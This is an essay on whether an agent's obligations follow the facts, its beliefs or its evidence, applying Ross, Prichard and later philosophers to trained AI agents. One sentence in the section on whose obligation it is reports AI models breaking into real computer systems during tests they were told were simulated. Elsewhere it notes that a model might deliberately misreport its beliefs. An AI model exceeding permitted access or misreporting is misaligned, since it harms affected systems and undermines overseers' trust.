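# Whether an AI agent's obligations follow the facts or the agent's beliefs about them

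## The question and the terms it needs

An agent often has to act without knowing everything that bears on its choice. If it acts sensibly on what it believes and the result is still bad, people may disagree about whether it did what it ought to have done. Moral philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about whether an agent's obligations depend on the facts, on its beliefs about them, or on what its evidence supports. The question now also matters for AI agents, computer systems that choose and carry out actions with little supervision, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake when such a system acts on incomplete information.

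The best-known small example comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Two men have each promised to return a book to a friend, and each sends it by post. One packs the book carelessly, but it arrives anyway. The other packs it carefully, but a railway accident destroys it. Ross held that only the careless man did his duty: "Success and failure are the only test, and a sufficient test". He granted that the careful man deserves more praise, but took praise to be a separate matter. He argued that the careless man must have done his duty because he need not send another copy, whereas the careful man still has to replace the book.

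That argument is weaker than it looks, because by the time the careful sender owes a second copy, he has heard about the accident, and so his beliefs and his evidence have changed along with the facts. Someone who thinks duty follows belief can say the sender did his duty on Monday and acquired a new one on Friday. Ross gave up his answer nine years later. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his 1939 book *Foundations of Ethics*, he credits the change to a lecture by H. A. Prichard, who argued that duty depends on what the agent thinks.

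### Three kinds of duty

Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, sets out three things the sender might have owed his friend: to return the book, to aim to return it, or to do whatever was most likely to get it there on time. Each answer fits a different general account of duty.

*Fact-relative duty* is what an agent ought to do given the facts, whether or not it can know them. Philosophers usually call this the objective view, but that label is awkward here because an AI agent's "objective" is its goal. *Belief-relative duty* is what an agent ought to do given what it believes about its situation, and is usually called the subjective view. *Evidence-relative duty* is what an agent ought to do given the evidence available to it, whatever it concludes from that evidence. Zimmerman defends this last view and calls it prospectivism.

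The example of the two senders distinguishes the facts from the agent's beliefs and evidence, but it does not distinguish belief from evidence. Zimmerman does this in *Living with Uncertainty* with the case of Jill, a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her, which she has not fully used, supports C. Her fact-relative duty is to prescribe A, her belief-relative duty is to prescribe B, and her evidence-relative duty is to prescribe C.

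One might reply that there is nothing to argue about, because "ought" has several senses. Derek Parfit took roughly this view in *On What Matters* (2011). As The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* explains, he defined an act as wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts were true. He defined fact-relative and evidence-relative senses in a similar way. He thought people should use all these senses and would argue less if they did.

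Distinguishing these senses of "ought" is useful, but Zimmerman objects that it doesn't answer the one question Jill has asked. If an adviser tells her that she ought to give A in one sense, B in another and C in a third, she still has to pick a drug, and she will ask which "ought" she should act on. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, finds a related problem in Parfit's own position. Parfit holds that only facts supply reasons for acting. He discusses someone who wrongly believes that running from a snake will save his life, when only standing still will. On Parfit's account, this person "ought rationally" to run but has no reason to. Parfit also says, however, that people who are deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative "ought", which leaves them guided by an "ought" they may have no reason to obey.

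### What a trained agent is

Most AI agents learn their behaviour rather than having programmers write it out line by line. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik describe one standard arrangement, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the world's state and takes one of the actions open to it. The world then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. A learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does.

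Suppose a library trains a software agent to send borrowed books back to their owners. The *objective* is the goal the library gives the agent or trains it towards, which here is that the owner has the book. The *reward* is a proxy for the objective, perhaps one point whenever a carrier's scanner records a delivery. The two can differ, since a scanner will also record a delivery to the wrong house. A *training target* is whatever the trainers score the agent's output against. It may be a reward, or it may be an action that a human clerk took in the same situation. For a language model, which is a system trained to produce text and the core of many current agents, it may be an answer that an expert wrote.

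The library's agent sees prices, past delivery records and perhaps a weather report, but not whether tomorrow's van will crash. Researchers use the term *belief state* for the probabilities that its observations support over the ways the world might be. The name is slightly misleading, because the observations support these probabilities whether or not the agent has worked them out. A belief state therefore belongs with evidence-relative duty, not belief-relative duty.

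There is an analogy with Ross's senders that Knoks and Slavkovik do not draw. The library could score its agent on whether the book arrived, or on whether the agent picked the carrier that looked best on the records. The first scheme looks fact-relative and the second evidence-relative. But the analogy is limited, because a trainer who rewards arrivals is shaping a policy over thousands of parcels, and can do that without holding that the agent acted wrongly on the day the van crashed.

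### What an agent's "belief" might be

An agent can have belief-relative duties only if it has beliefs, and it is not obvious what counts as a belief in a machine. The word might refer to a probability that the agent's behaviour reflects, a statement it makes when asked, or something inside it, such as a pattern in the numbers a network computes while producing an answer.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural idea on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 separate prompts per case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision that depended on it. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, would predict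 the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

They also compared instructions that should lead to the same choices. For anyone maximising the average result, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking whenever the event's probability exceeds one third. Offering a model that bet should therefore have the same effect as telling it to act whenever the probability exceeds one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when offered the bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

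What a model states can differ from what its behaviour implies, however. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and then, in a fresh conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had, also knowing its diagnosis should not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. By their most sensitive test, it did improve them for every combination of model and medical task. Adding the diagnosis cut prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and some of those smaller averages are hard to distinguish from zero. Smolin and Wilder, working partly with newer models, found that in the best of them one stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power of all the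 other answers together. So a strong model's statements are a decent guide to what it will do, at least on single decisions of this kind. Yamin and colleagues caution that their tests would not catch a sophisticated agent that misreported on purpose.

Internal states are harder to identify. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. But probes usually learn from examples that people have labelled. Yamin and colleagues point out that these labels bring in outside information, which makes it unclear whether the result is the model's own belief. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires any particular internal state.

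None of this work is about duty, but it matters for applying belief-relative duty to a machine. Suppose the library's agent reports that a carrier is 95% reliable, then insures every parcel as if the figure were 60%. It wasted money if we judge it by the probability it reported, but did nothing odd if we judge it by the probability its behaviour reflects. If the only evidence for a belief is the act being judged, however, no act could ever go against the agent's beliefs, and the agent could never breach a belief-relative duty. Smolin and Wilder's method offers a way to avoid this problem, because they infer the belief from some responses and test it on others, so an act can fail to fit the inferred belief.

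A model may not have just one belief about a case. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, roughly half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The belief may therefore belong to a particular run of the model rather than to the model as such.

### Whose obligation it is

"An AI agent's obligation" can mean a duty that the agent itself has, as a person can, or the standard people use to design the agent and judge its actions. Whether any machine has duties of its own is contested, and the other questions should not have to wait until that is settled.

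The question can be asked without assuming that an AI agent has obligations in the way people do. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) asks how an all-purpose decision-making system should decide, and explicitly does not assume that it has moral or rational obligations as people do. She assumes only that it can decide in better and worse ways, and that this matters when people evaluate how they have designed it. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar allowance for readers who will not call something a moral agent if nobody can hold it responsible. Those readers should still agree that even a very simple system can harm people, and that its acts can be assessed as harmful or beneficial.

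Neither paper addresses whether such a standard should follow the facts, the agent's beliefs or its evidence, but the question plainly arises. If machines can have duties, it arises for them just as it did for Ross's sender, and if they cannot, a designer must still decide whether to count a lost parcel against an agent that chose the carrier with the best record. The stakes can be much higher than a parcel. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests in which they had been told that everything was simulated. Like Ross, the designers choose without knowing how things will turn out, and one can also ask whether the outcome or the evidence determines if they chose rightly.

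### Ignorance of what?

Ross's sender knows what he promised and knows that he should keep his word, but he lacks a fact about the post. The 1939 chapter *The General Nature of What Is Right* separates errors about the circumstances from errors about what those circumstances require. Suppose the sender wrongly thinks both that his friend has moved to Leeds and that a promise lapses when the other person moves away. The act that fits the real circumstances is to take the book to the friend's old address. The act that would fit the circumstances as he imagines them is to post it to Leeds. The act he thinks fitting is to keep the book.

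In his later work, Ross held that a person's duty is to do what he himself thinks fitting, even where his moral opinion is mistaken. His reason was that a person must be able to do his duty while believing it to be his duty. He admitted that this puts a "double dose of subjectivity" into duty, and said that nobody should be content with having acted on a mistaken conscience. Zimmerman objects that on this view any act, however vile, would be right so long as the agent thought it best. Belief-relative duty, as defined above, concerns what the agent thinks about its situation, so someone can hold that factual mistakes change what an agent ought to do and still deny that moral mistakes do.

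Trained agents can also be ignorant of the objective that someone has specified for them. The library's agent might know everything about the carriers and still not know whether the library wants its books back quickly or cheaply. In one way this is ordinary factual ignorance, since what the library wants is a fact. It needs separate treatment because the objective is also the standard for judging the agent's choices, so an agent that is wrong about it can do very well by the wrong standard. Knowing the objective also doesn't settle what is morally right. The agent might fully understand that the library wants it to read people's private letters to find their addresses, but that wouldn't make reading them right.

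The nearest published parallel to this three-way division is Robinson's, although she writes about disagreement among the people a system's decisions affect, not about what the system doesn't know. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, the system can treat their opinions as evidence. If they want different holidays, there is no truth to find, and the system should look for a fair compromise. If they disagree about whether they are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity, Robinson thinks it far from obvious what sort of solution is needed. The second case is an imperfect match, because an agent that is unsure what its user wants usually has a truth to find and can often find it by asking.

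## Prichard's argument that duty depends on what the agent thinks

The lecture that changed Ross's mind, H. A. Prichard's "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (1932), deals with the simplest of these kinds of ignorance, where someone knows the moral rules but is unsure of the circumstances. Prichard was the leading figure among the Oxford moral philosophers Ross worked with. Prichard (1969), in *Obowiązek i nieznajomość faktów*, the lecture's Polish translation, admits at the start that the question hardly matters in practical life, but thinks it matters for theory. He eventually concludes that duty depends on what the agent thinks, though he finds almost as much wrong with this answer as with the alternative.

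### The full form of a moral rule

Prichard begins by arguing that to act is to cause some existing thing to change its state. People cause some changes directly, such as moving their heads, and others indirectly, by causing something else that leads to them. Someone who writes to a friend with family news directly does little more than put ink on paper. The friend learns the news as a later effect, which is not wholly the writer's doing. Moral rules always concern such later effects. Even telling the truth means making sounds that cause another person to know what you think.

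The usual wording of a rule also leaves out some conditions. "Support your parents if they are poor" applies only to someone who has poor parents willing to take the money and who is able to help them. Once these conditions are stated, every rule has the same form. If someone's situation contains a thing of kind A that can be in state x, and he can directly do something that would put A in that state, he ought to do it. For the poor parents, A is the parents and x is their having enough to live on.

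Both conditions concern the situation, not what the person thinks. So anyone who accepts ordinary moral rules has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that duty is fact-relative. Prichard sees why people would welcome this view. They don't like to think that their duties depend on their own state of mind, and they would like to believe that someone who has done his duty has really helped, rather than just done something he expected to help.

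### Duties that nobody could know about

A person may not know whether a rule applies to him now, because he may not know whether his parents are in difficulties or whether the man in front of him is ill. The condition about effects is even harder to confirm, because Prichard thinks nobody ever knows what an act will cause. A doctor who gives a patient medicine doesn't know that it will cure him, and if the patient recovers, the doctor still doesn't know that the medicine was the cause. So if duty depends on the facts, no one can know that he has any particular duty, or even that anyone has ever had one.

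Prichard applies this to people who once sincerely thought they had a duty to torture heretics. He thinks they disagree with us about what torture achieves. If duty follows the facts, he says, we have to say that nobody knows or ever will know who is right, and that the torturers may have been right.

It also follows that no one could ever do his duty because it is his duty, since for Prichard that means doing it because he knows it is his duty. A man might also do his duty while believing that he was doing wrong. Suppose he shouts out of spite at someone he thinks is asleep, but the person has fainted and the shout revives them. Or he might do his duty without suspecting it, if he shouted only to attract a passer-by and never noticed that anyone had fainted.

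In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, Ross says the argument casts doubt only on our knowledge of what we ought to do here and now. We can still know general rules that begin with "if". A geometer can know what would follow if the figure on the page were a triangle, even though he never knows that it really is one. Similarly, someone can know that if an act would relieve his parents' poverty, he ought to do it.

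How serious that threat is depends on what counts as knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, Prichard relies here on a theory of knowledge that he took from his teacher, John Cook Wilson. That theory sets a very demanding standard. By everyday standards, a nurse does know that lighting a fire will warm the room, and someone who accepts those standards can say both that duty follows the facts and that people often know their duties. People would be ignorant of their duties only when they were in real doubt about the facts, which doesn't seem absurd. Ross himself thinks that people often have to admit they don't know what they ought to do, and he counts this in favour of the fact-relative view.

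Zimmerman raises a different objection. On his reconstruction, Ross's version of the argument needs the premise that a person can always know whether he is fulfilling an obligation. Zimmerman calls this premise startling and adds that it can't be used to support a view of obligation, because it already presupposes one. Prichard's defenders can use a weaker premise. *H. A. Prichard's Moral Epistemology* (1988), a dissertation that develops and defends his position, calls this the Argument From Knowledge, and one of its two main claims is only that we sometimes know what we ought to do. That claim is much easier to accept, but the fact-relative view conflicts with it only if people never know what their acts will cause, so the argument still depends on the demanding standard.

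The spiteful shouter is a problem for the fact-relative view on any account of knowledge. But a defender of that view can say that the shouter did what he ought to have done and deserves no credit for it, as Ross once said of the careless sender.

### Thinking something likely

If the facts don't fix a person's duty, Prichard thinks the person's state of mind must, and the obvious candidate is what the person thinks likely. On this view, a man ought to shout because he thinks it likely that the person in front of him has fainted and that shouting would revive him. This makes duties much easier to discover, because Prichard holds that a man can no more be wrong about whether he thinks something likely than about whether he is in pain.

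But he also finds several problems with it. On a view of this kind, beings who know everything would be obliged to shout because they know that shouting will revive the man. That seems backwards, because one would expect the reason to be that shouting will revive him, not that they know it will. Both views imply that these beings should shout, and differ only over the reason.

Another problem is deciding how likely a good result must be before someone has a duty to act. Nobody has a duty to shout on the faintest chance that it will help, and the chance required varies with how much good shouting might do. Prichard concludes that in borderline cases a person can't tell whether he thinks the good result is likely enough, and so may have a duty he can't discover, which was also the objection to the fact-relative view.

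Prichard doesn't offer a rule for setting the threshold, though one would help. Suppose reviving the man would be worth twenty times the harm of disturbing everyone nearby, and a shout is certain to disturb them. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should then shout if he thinks the chance of reviving the man is above 5%. This threshold is exact, but someone with a vague hunch may have no idea whether his hunch amounts to 4% or 6%.

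So borderline cases remain. They may be fairly rare for people, and Prichard treats them as a difficulty of detail, but they could be much more common for a language model. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the probability that a model stated depended heavily on which piece of reasoning came before it. Prichard's comparison with pain, which he made with only human beings in mind, fits such a system badly.

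The view also makes a person's duty change whenever his opinion does. A man who thinks it barely possible that shouting would help has no duty to shout, but he acquires one if he comes to think it likely a minute later. Stranger still, on a strict reading, someone who takes it for granted that shouting will work, without judging it likely, has no duty to shout.

Prichard deals with these last two cases by adding a requirement to think. A person ought to shout only if he has considered the circumstances as fully as he can and still thinks that shouting would help. If he hasn't yet considered them, his duty is to do so. Prichard denies that this duty arises because he may then turn out to have a duty to shout, since a duty to do one thing can't come from another duty that won't exist until he has done the first. A doctor may have a duty to take a hospital post, but not because he would then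 have a duty to operate on its patients. Besides, if the duty to shout arose only after he had thought about the matter, a man could escape it by refusing to think. Prichard concludes that there is a single duty with a condition inside it: to consider the matter and then, if a certain opinion results, to act on it.

This deals with hasty people, but not with people who think long and hard and still reach an absurd conclusion. What they ought to do still depends on that conclusion.

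### The driver at the junction

Prichard next asks which view fits what people ordinarily think. Two habits seem to favour the view that duty depends on the facts. When people have no doubts about a situation, they infer what they ought to do directly from what they take the facts to be. They also argue about duties by arguing about facts. If a friend thinks he ought to vote for X, someone may try to convince him that he ought to vote for Y by showing that the candidates would not behave as he expects.

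Prichard's main example counts against the fact-relative view. Someone is driving along a side road towards a main road and doesn't know whether anything is coming. On the fact-relative view, he has a duty to slow down only if there is in fact traffic, so the most he can think beforehand is that he probably has this duty. On this view, if he slows down and finds the main road empty, he should conclude that he was mistaken about his duty. Hardly anyone would agree. People think he definitely ought to have slowed down as long as there was some chance of traffic, even though the road turned out to be empty.

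Prichard gives two similar cases that Ross leaves out. In the first, a car is approaching a fork where a landslide has just hit one branch. A bystander has no idea which branch the driver will take or whether he knows about the landslide, but ought to stop the car. In the second, a nurse ought to light a fire in a sickroom unless she thinks there is practically no chance of frost by morning. Prichard compares such duties to "an insurance in the interest of some one else". He anticipates that someone who believes duty depends on the facts could reply that the bystander stops the car to avoid the risk of neglecting his duty, knowing that he may have no duty to stop it. Prichard answers that nobody thinks of it that way, and that people simply think the bystander ought to stop the car.

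Insurance is a good comparison because a policy can be worth buying even if it never pays out. But the driver example doesn't show that duty depends on *belief*. The driver knows that his evidence leaves open the possibility of traffic, so he has a duty to slow down whether duty depends on his beliefs or on his evidence. The two views give different answers if his belief is absurd. Suppose he can hear lorries on the main road but is certain it is empty because his horoscope promised him a clear run. He has thought it over as fully as he can and remains certain. If duty depends on what he thinks, he has no duty to slow down. Many people who agree with Prichard about the original driver would disagree with him here.

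Prichard also argues that "probably" expresses the speaker's state of mind. People say "He has probably fainted" as if they were reporting a fact about the man, but Prichard says there is no such fact, because the man either has fainted or hasn't. Since people constantly use "probably" when they discuss what they ought to do, he concludes that their ordinary thinking depends on belief more than they realise. If this argument worked, evidence would have no role separate from belief.

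The first half of this is hard to dispute when the man is already lying on the ground, but the second half is hasty. "He has probably fainted" could mean that the evidence strongly supports his having fainted. His pallor and the way he fell support it whether or not an onlooker draws the conclusion. That support isn't a fact about the man's body alone, but it isn't the onlooker's state of mind either. Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, thinks highly of Prichard but complains that he tended to treat a question as having only two answers, his own and one that hardly anyone would want to defend. Hurka is discussing Prichard's readings of other philosophers, but the complaint also fits the lecture, where Prichard says outright that there is no third view, although evidence-relative duty is a third view.

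Prichard still has to explain why people argue about the facts. His answer is that someone who argues with the voter is trying to change the voter's opinion, and with it his duty, rather than to show him what his duty already is. This person thinks the voter would bring about bad results by doing his present duty. Once the argument is over, what the voter ought to do depends on what he then thinks, whether or not anyone has persuaded him.

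Prichard accepts that, on his view, a would-be torturer ought to torture a heretic if he has heard every objection and is still firmly convinced that torture, and only torture, will save the heretic's soul. He also holds that everyone else ought to stop the torturer. He sees no inconsistency, because people quite often have a duty to prevent others from doing theirs. Otherwise, he says, few people could fight for their country with a clear conscience. He is right that the two duties are consistent, but the duty to stop the torturer doesn't make it any easier to believe that the torturer ought to go ahead.

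### Setting oneself to act

By this point Prichard thinks both views face difficulties. The fundamental objection to his own is that a duty ought to depend on what the act would actually achieve, not on what someone thinks it would achieve. He tries to resolve these difficulties by questioning two of his earlier assumptions.

Prichard argues that a person's duty is never to bring something about, but only to "set himself" to bring it about, by which he means trying to. He holds that there is no special activity of causing changes. If you ask someone how he moved his hand, he will say that he did it by trying to, or perhaps, in an odd case, by trying to move the other hand. The trying was the activity, and the movement was its result. Nobody can be sure of the result. A person may fail to thread a needle, and for all he knows he has become paralysed since he last moved his arm, but his effort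 would be the same whether or not he succeeded.

This makes the fact-relative view less attractive. If what a person ought to do may achieve nothing, it is less tempting to think that he has a duty to do it only if it will succeed. But Prichard admits that the fundamental objection remains, because the duty to try still seems to depend on the agent's thinking that trying would work.

Ross took this to be the most important point in the lecture. In *The General Nature of What Is Right* he writes that an agent's exertion "is all that is his", and so all that anyone can require of him. Another person can have at most a claim that I try to save his life, not a claim that I succeed. Ross also explains that this doesn't make duty a matter of motive, because a man can set himself to do the same thing from different motives. He may set himself to repay a debt because he ought to, because he wants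 to avoid being sued, or because he hopes the money will be bad for his creditor.

Zimmerman thinks the argument confuses the distinction between direct and indirect control with the distinction between complete and partial control. People control their efforts directly and the results of those efforts indirectly. A man who moves his hand and thereby flips a switch, turns on a light and alerts a prowler may control all of these events, though he controls only his effort directly. Even his control over his effort is incomplete, because it depends on things he had no say in, such as having been born. If duty required complete control, nobody would have any duties. If partial control is enough, a person can have a duty to get the light on, and Ross's sender can have a duty to get the book back to his friend.

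This seems right, so the possibility of paralysis doesn't limit duty to trying. Zimmerman also asks where a duty merely to aim at the book's arrival could come from. The sender presumably thinks he should aim at it because he thinks the book ought to arrive, so the duty to aim looks like a by-product of a duty to return the book. The claim that duty is only to try also doesn't favour either the view that duty follows the facts or the view that it follows the agent's beliefs. Someone could hold that the sender has a duty only to try, and that he has it because trying is in fact what best suits his situation, whatever he thinks.

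According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prichard wrote in 1945 that he had been wrong to call the activity "setting oneself to cause" a change. He called it "willing" a change instead, usually a movement of the body.

### An obligation as a feature of the agent

The other assumption is that being obligatory is a feature of an act, as being good might be. If it were, it would have to depend on what the act was really like. Prichard replies that no act has a feature of "ought-to-be-doneness". A man may have a duty to do something he never does. The duty exists even though the act doesn't, so it can't be a feature of the act. Instead, the fact that *he* ought to do it is a feature of him. Once this is clear, Prichard says, "there is nothing to prevent its existence depending on our having certain thoughts". It would be absurd to say that an act would be right because someone thinks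 it would have a certain effect, but it isn't absurd to say that he *ought* to set himself to do it because he thinks it would.

This step removes the fundamental objection, but critics have not been impressed by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher C. D. Broad doubted that the argument was very formidable. The entry itself credits the argument with correcting a false picture of choice, in which fully formed acts lie in front of us like chocolates in a box. Someone who owes money has no particular act already set out for him to do tomorrow, and many different acts would pay the debt. Hurka says that Prichard could worry at great length about questions that seem not to merit the attention, and gives as an example whether an act that nobody has yet performed can have properties. Zimmerman says that he hasn't found a plausible way to get from this claim about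 obligation to the belief-relative view.

Many features of a person don't depend on what he thinks. A debtor, for example, is in debt whether he knows it or not. Prichard says that an obligation, as a feature of ourselves, must depend on some fact about ourselves. That may be true, but the fact need not be a belief. Having made a promise is a fact about the person who made it, and so is standing next to someone who has fainted. At most, the argument shows that duty *could* depend on belief, which removes an objection to his view but gives no reason to accept it.

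Prichard's argument may also have a drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems at this stage to treat rightness as a feature of acts and obligation as a feature of agents. If so, someone could have an obligation to do what is in fact wrong. The entry describes this as unsettling, and says that there is no trace of it in his later work and that Ross seems not to have noticed it.

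Ross thought this second step "both true and important" but unnecessary. The fundamental objection was that an act can't be right merely because someone thinks it has a certain character. But if the duty is to set oneself to bring something about, the effort really has the relevant character. When a man sets himself to revive someone, he really is attempting to revive him, even if he fails, and there is no reason why his effort shouldn't be right because of that. Ross's reply accounts for what the man is trying to do, but it doesn't obviously account for how likely he thinks he is to succeed. Someone who whispers with almost no hope and someone who shouts with high hopes may both be trying to revive the same person, and Prichard meant his view to distinguish between them.

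After dealing with the objections, Prichard appeals to reflection rather than a final proof. He asks his listeners to consider a case as fully as they can and ask whether what they ought to do depends on the situation or on their thoughts about it. He is confident they will find that they know, rather than merely believe, that it depends on their thoughts, and that they will see this most quickly in cases where they are very unsure of the facts. But in those cases an honest person's opinion is likely to match their evidence, so they are the worst cases for telling whether duty depends on opinion or on evidence.

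### Ross's conversion

Ross found the lecture "so conclusive" that he thought he could do no better than summarise it, but he added an argument of his own in *The General Nature of What Is Right*. He suggests that a man ought to do whatever he could reasonably choose if his aim were to do his duty. He couldn't reasonably choose to post a book carelessly, even if by some fluke it would arrive, or to do something that would succeed for reasons only a wiser or better-informed person could foresee. That leaves doing what he himself thinks likely to succeed.

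Zimmerman calls this a poor argument, though he thinks Ross was partly right. A believer in fact-relative duty may insist that there is always a reason to do what in fact suits the situation best. Even if the argument defeats that view, it supports Ross's new one only if following one's own opinion is the only reasonable option. Ross's remark about wiser people is meant to show this, and it is plausible when they know things the agent cannot know. It is much less plausible for Jill, the doctor whose evidence supports a drug other than the one she believes to be best. Few people would call it reasonable for her to ignore test results on her desk.

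Ross went further than Prichard and held that a person's duty is the act he thinks fits his view of the facts. He said Prichard's argument shows that duty isn't the act that fits the facts. The argument doesn't decide between the act that fits the agent's view of the facts and the act that the agent *thinks* fits that view, because the lecture is about ignorance of fact, and even the torturer is mistaken about what torture achieves. Ross argued that if it is paradoxical to tell someone he ought to do what will have the best effects although he thinks it won't, it is just as paradoxical to tell him he ought to do what best fits his opinions although he thinks it doesn't.

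This sounds circular, as if an act became right because someone thought it right. Ross replies that there are two kinds of fit. The agent thinks that an act fits the circumstances as he sees them, and because he thinks so, the act fits his conviction. It really does fit his conviction, even if he is wrong about whether it fits the circumstances, so there is no circle. But this second fit is a sort of consistency between a person's conviction and his conduct, and the question was whether that is enough to make an act his duty.

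Ross also argued from blame. He thought it is part of the idea of an obligation that failing to meet it deserves blame, and that people blame a man less for following a mistaken conscience than for doing the right thing while believing it wrong. Zimmerman replies that this leaves no room for excuses, because people sometimes do wrong without being to blame. For example, a sender whose carefully packed book is lost in the post might say he did wrong but is not to blame. Ross had kept duty and blame apart in 1930, and Zimmerman thinks that earlier position was better.

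Zimmerman's several other objections to Ross's final view, besides the one about vile acts, don't all apply equally to Prichard. One is that if people knew Ross's view was true, they could hardly ever be wrong about their own duties, and conscientious inquiry into them would be pointless. Prichard can avoid much of this objection because, on his view, a person can still misjudge what his beliefs about the facts require of him, and he has to think the facts through before he acts.

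Prichard is more exposed to the objection that someone with no relevant beliefs has no duties. A man so lost in thought that he walks past an unconscious stranger without noticing has no opinion about whether shouting would help. Prichard would say that the man ought to consider the question, but he introduces that duty for someone to whom the possibility that shouting might help has occurred, and it never occurs to this man.

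The last objection applies to both of them and uses Ross's own reasoning about paralysis. Ross limited duty to trying because people can have a duty to do only what they can do. But someone who is about to faint without knowing it may be unable even to try, though he believes that he can and should. If his beliefs determine his duty, he has a duty to do something he can't do.

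## The case for duty that depends on the facts

None of this shows that Ross was right in 1930, but the view he abandoned has had other defenders. G. E. Moore argued for it in 1912, twenty years before Prichard's lecture. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, lists Moore, the early Ross and Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) among its defenders, and defends it himself, with qualifications. He thinks no argument against it is conclusive, but allows that one might succeed, in which case duty would depend partly on the facts and partly on how things look to the agent.

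Graham illustrates the view with a case in which Chen is standing by a light switch. She believes that flipping it will only turn on the light, and all her evidence supports this. In fact, flipping it will set off a bomb and kill twenty innocent people. If duty depends on the facts, it is wrong for Chen to flip the switch.

On Graham's strict definition, nothing about how the world seems to Chen can affect whether her act is wrong. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, points out that this can't be quite right, because if ignorance never affected duty, it seems nobody would ever have a duty to learn anything. On a sensible version, a doctor's ignorance can give her a duty to look something up but can't change which drug she ought to prescribe. The rival view needs a similar adjustment. Graham notes that Zimmerman makes duty depend mainly on evidence but also on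 what the agent is able to do, which is a fact the agent may be wrong about. Zimmerman therefore avoids the problem Ross had with the man who is about to faint.

Zimmerman shows that the fact-relative view fits any theory that ranks a person's options, not only Moore's theory that people ought to do whatever will actually have the best consequences. Someone who believes in rights can rank options by how well they fulfill people's rights, and someone who believes in virtue can rank them by the kindness or cruelty they show. Either can then say that a person ought to take whichever option in fact ranks highest.

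### Wanting to know

Someone who wonders what to do seems to be looking for an answer that already exists. A doctor who can't decide between two drugs reads the journals and orders tests. This makes sense if her duty depends on the facts, because better evidence will usually bring her closer to knowing which drug she ought to give. Her research is harder to explain if her duty depends on the evidence she has when she acts, since even a little evidence will support some choice, and that choice will be her duty. Kiesewetter, who defends evidence-relative duty, raises the objection himself that she could just as well do nothing, or destroy some of the evidence to get a clearer answer.

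He accepts that she ought to keep looking. She may already have evidence that a night in the library could make the patient much better off. But she also sees that night as a way to find out which drug she ought to give tomorrow, and a simple evidence-relative view implies that her research only changes which drug that is.

Kiesewetter's solution is that tomorrow's duty depends on the evidence she would have tomorrow if she searched as she ought to between now and then. If a proper search would reveal that the newer drug is the cure, it is already true tonight that she ought to give it tomorrow, so she can discover this by searching. On his view, her duty does not depend on the best evidence she could possibly get. If a former colleague made the crucial discovery last week but she has no reason to call him, his discovery does not affect her duty, because she could search exactly as she should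 and never hear of it.

This may seem to start a regress, since how she ought to search would depend on how she ought to search for evidence about searching. Kiesewetter replies that the chain ends at once, because what she ought to do now depends only on the evidence she has now. More strangely, her duty can change overnight. If she goes to bed instead of to the library, by morning it may be too late to learn anything, and then it will no longer be true that she ought to give the newer drug. Kiesewetter accepts this and compares it to saying that someone has a new haircut, which may be true today and false in two months.

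Spelman (2017) defends the belief-relative view in the dissertation *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* and gives a simpler reply. A doctor who asks which drug she "ought" to give wants to know which drug is best, and everyone agrees that this depends on the facts. She isn't asking about her moral obligations, which she presumably already knows, given the medical information she has. When people do ask about their obligations, they often describe the situation as they see it. For example, someone who finds a valuable object in the street may ask a friend how hard he has to try to trace the owner.

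This seems right about the doctor. Her search shows that she cares about the facts, but a person can care about the facts without having a duty that depends on them. Kiesewetter makes this point with an example about belief. Someone who wants to believe the truth about a tossed coin but hasn't seen how it landed ought not to believe it landed heads, even if it did.

### The better-informed adviser

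Advice is harder for the other views to explain. Kiesewetter introduces a doctor whose evidence indicates that treatment A will cure her patient and treatment B will kill him, when the reverse is true. Suppose a colleague who knows this walks in, and she asks him what she ought to do. He will tell her that she ought to give B. That is the only good advice he could offer, and it seems true. But her evidence at that moment supports A, so a simple evidence-relative view implies that he has told her something false. (Kiesewetter develops the problem with a three-drug case of Frank Jackson's, but it has the same structure.)

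Graham's 2010 article *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation* rests partly on an example that Spelman retells as follows. Phoebe has promised Kenneth to turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is 6 p.m., but all her evidence indicates that it isn't. She asks you what she is morally obliged to do, and you answer that she is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks your answer is true, and that no plausible theory based on her beliefs or evidence can explain why.

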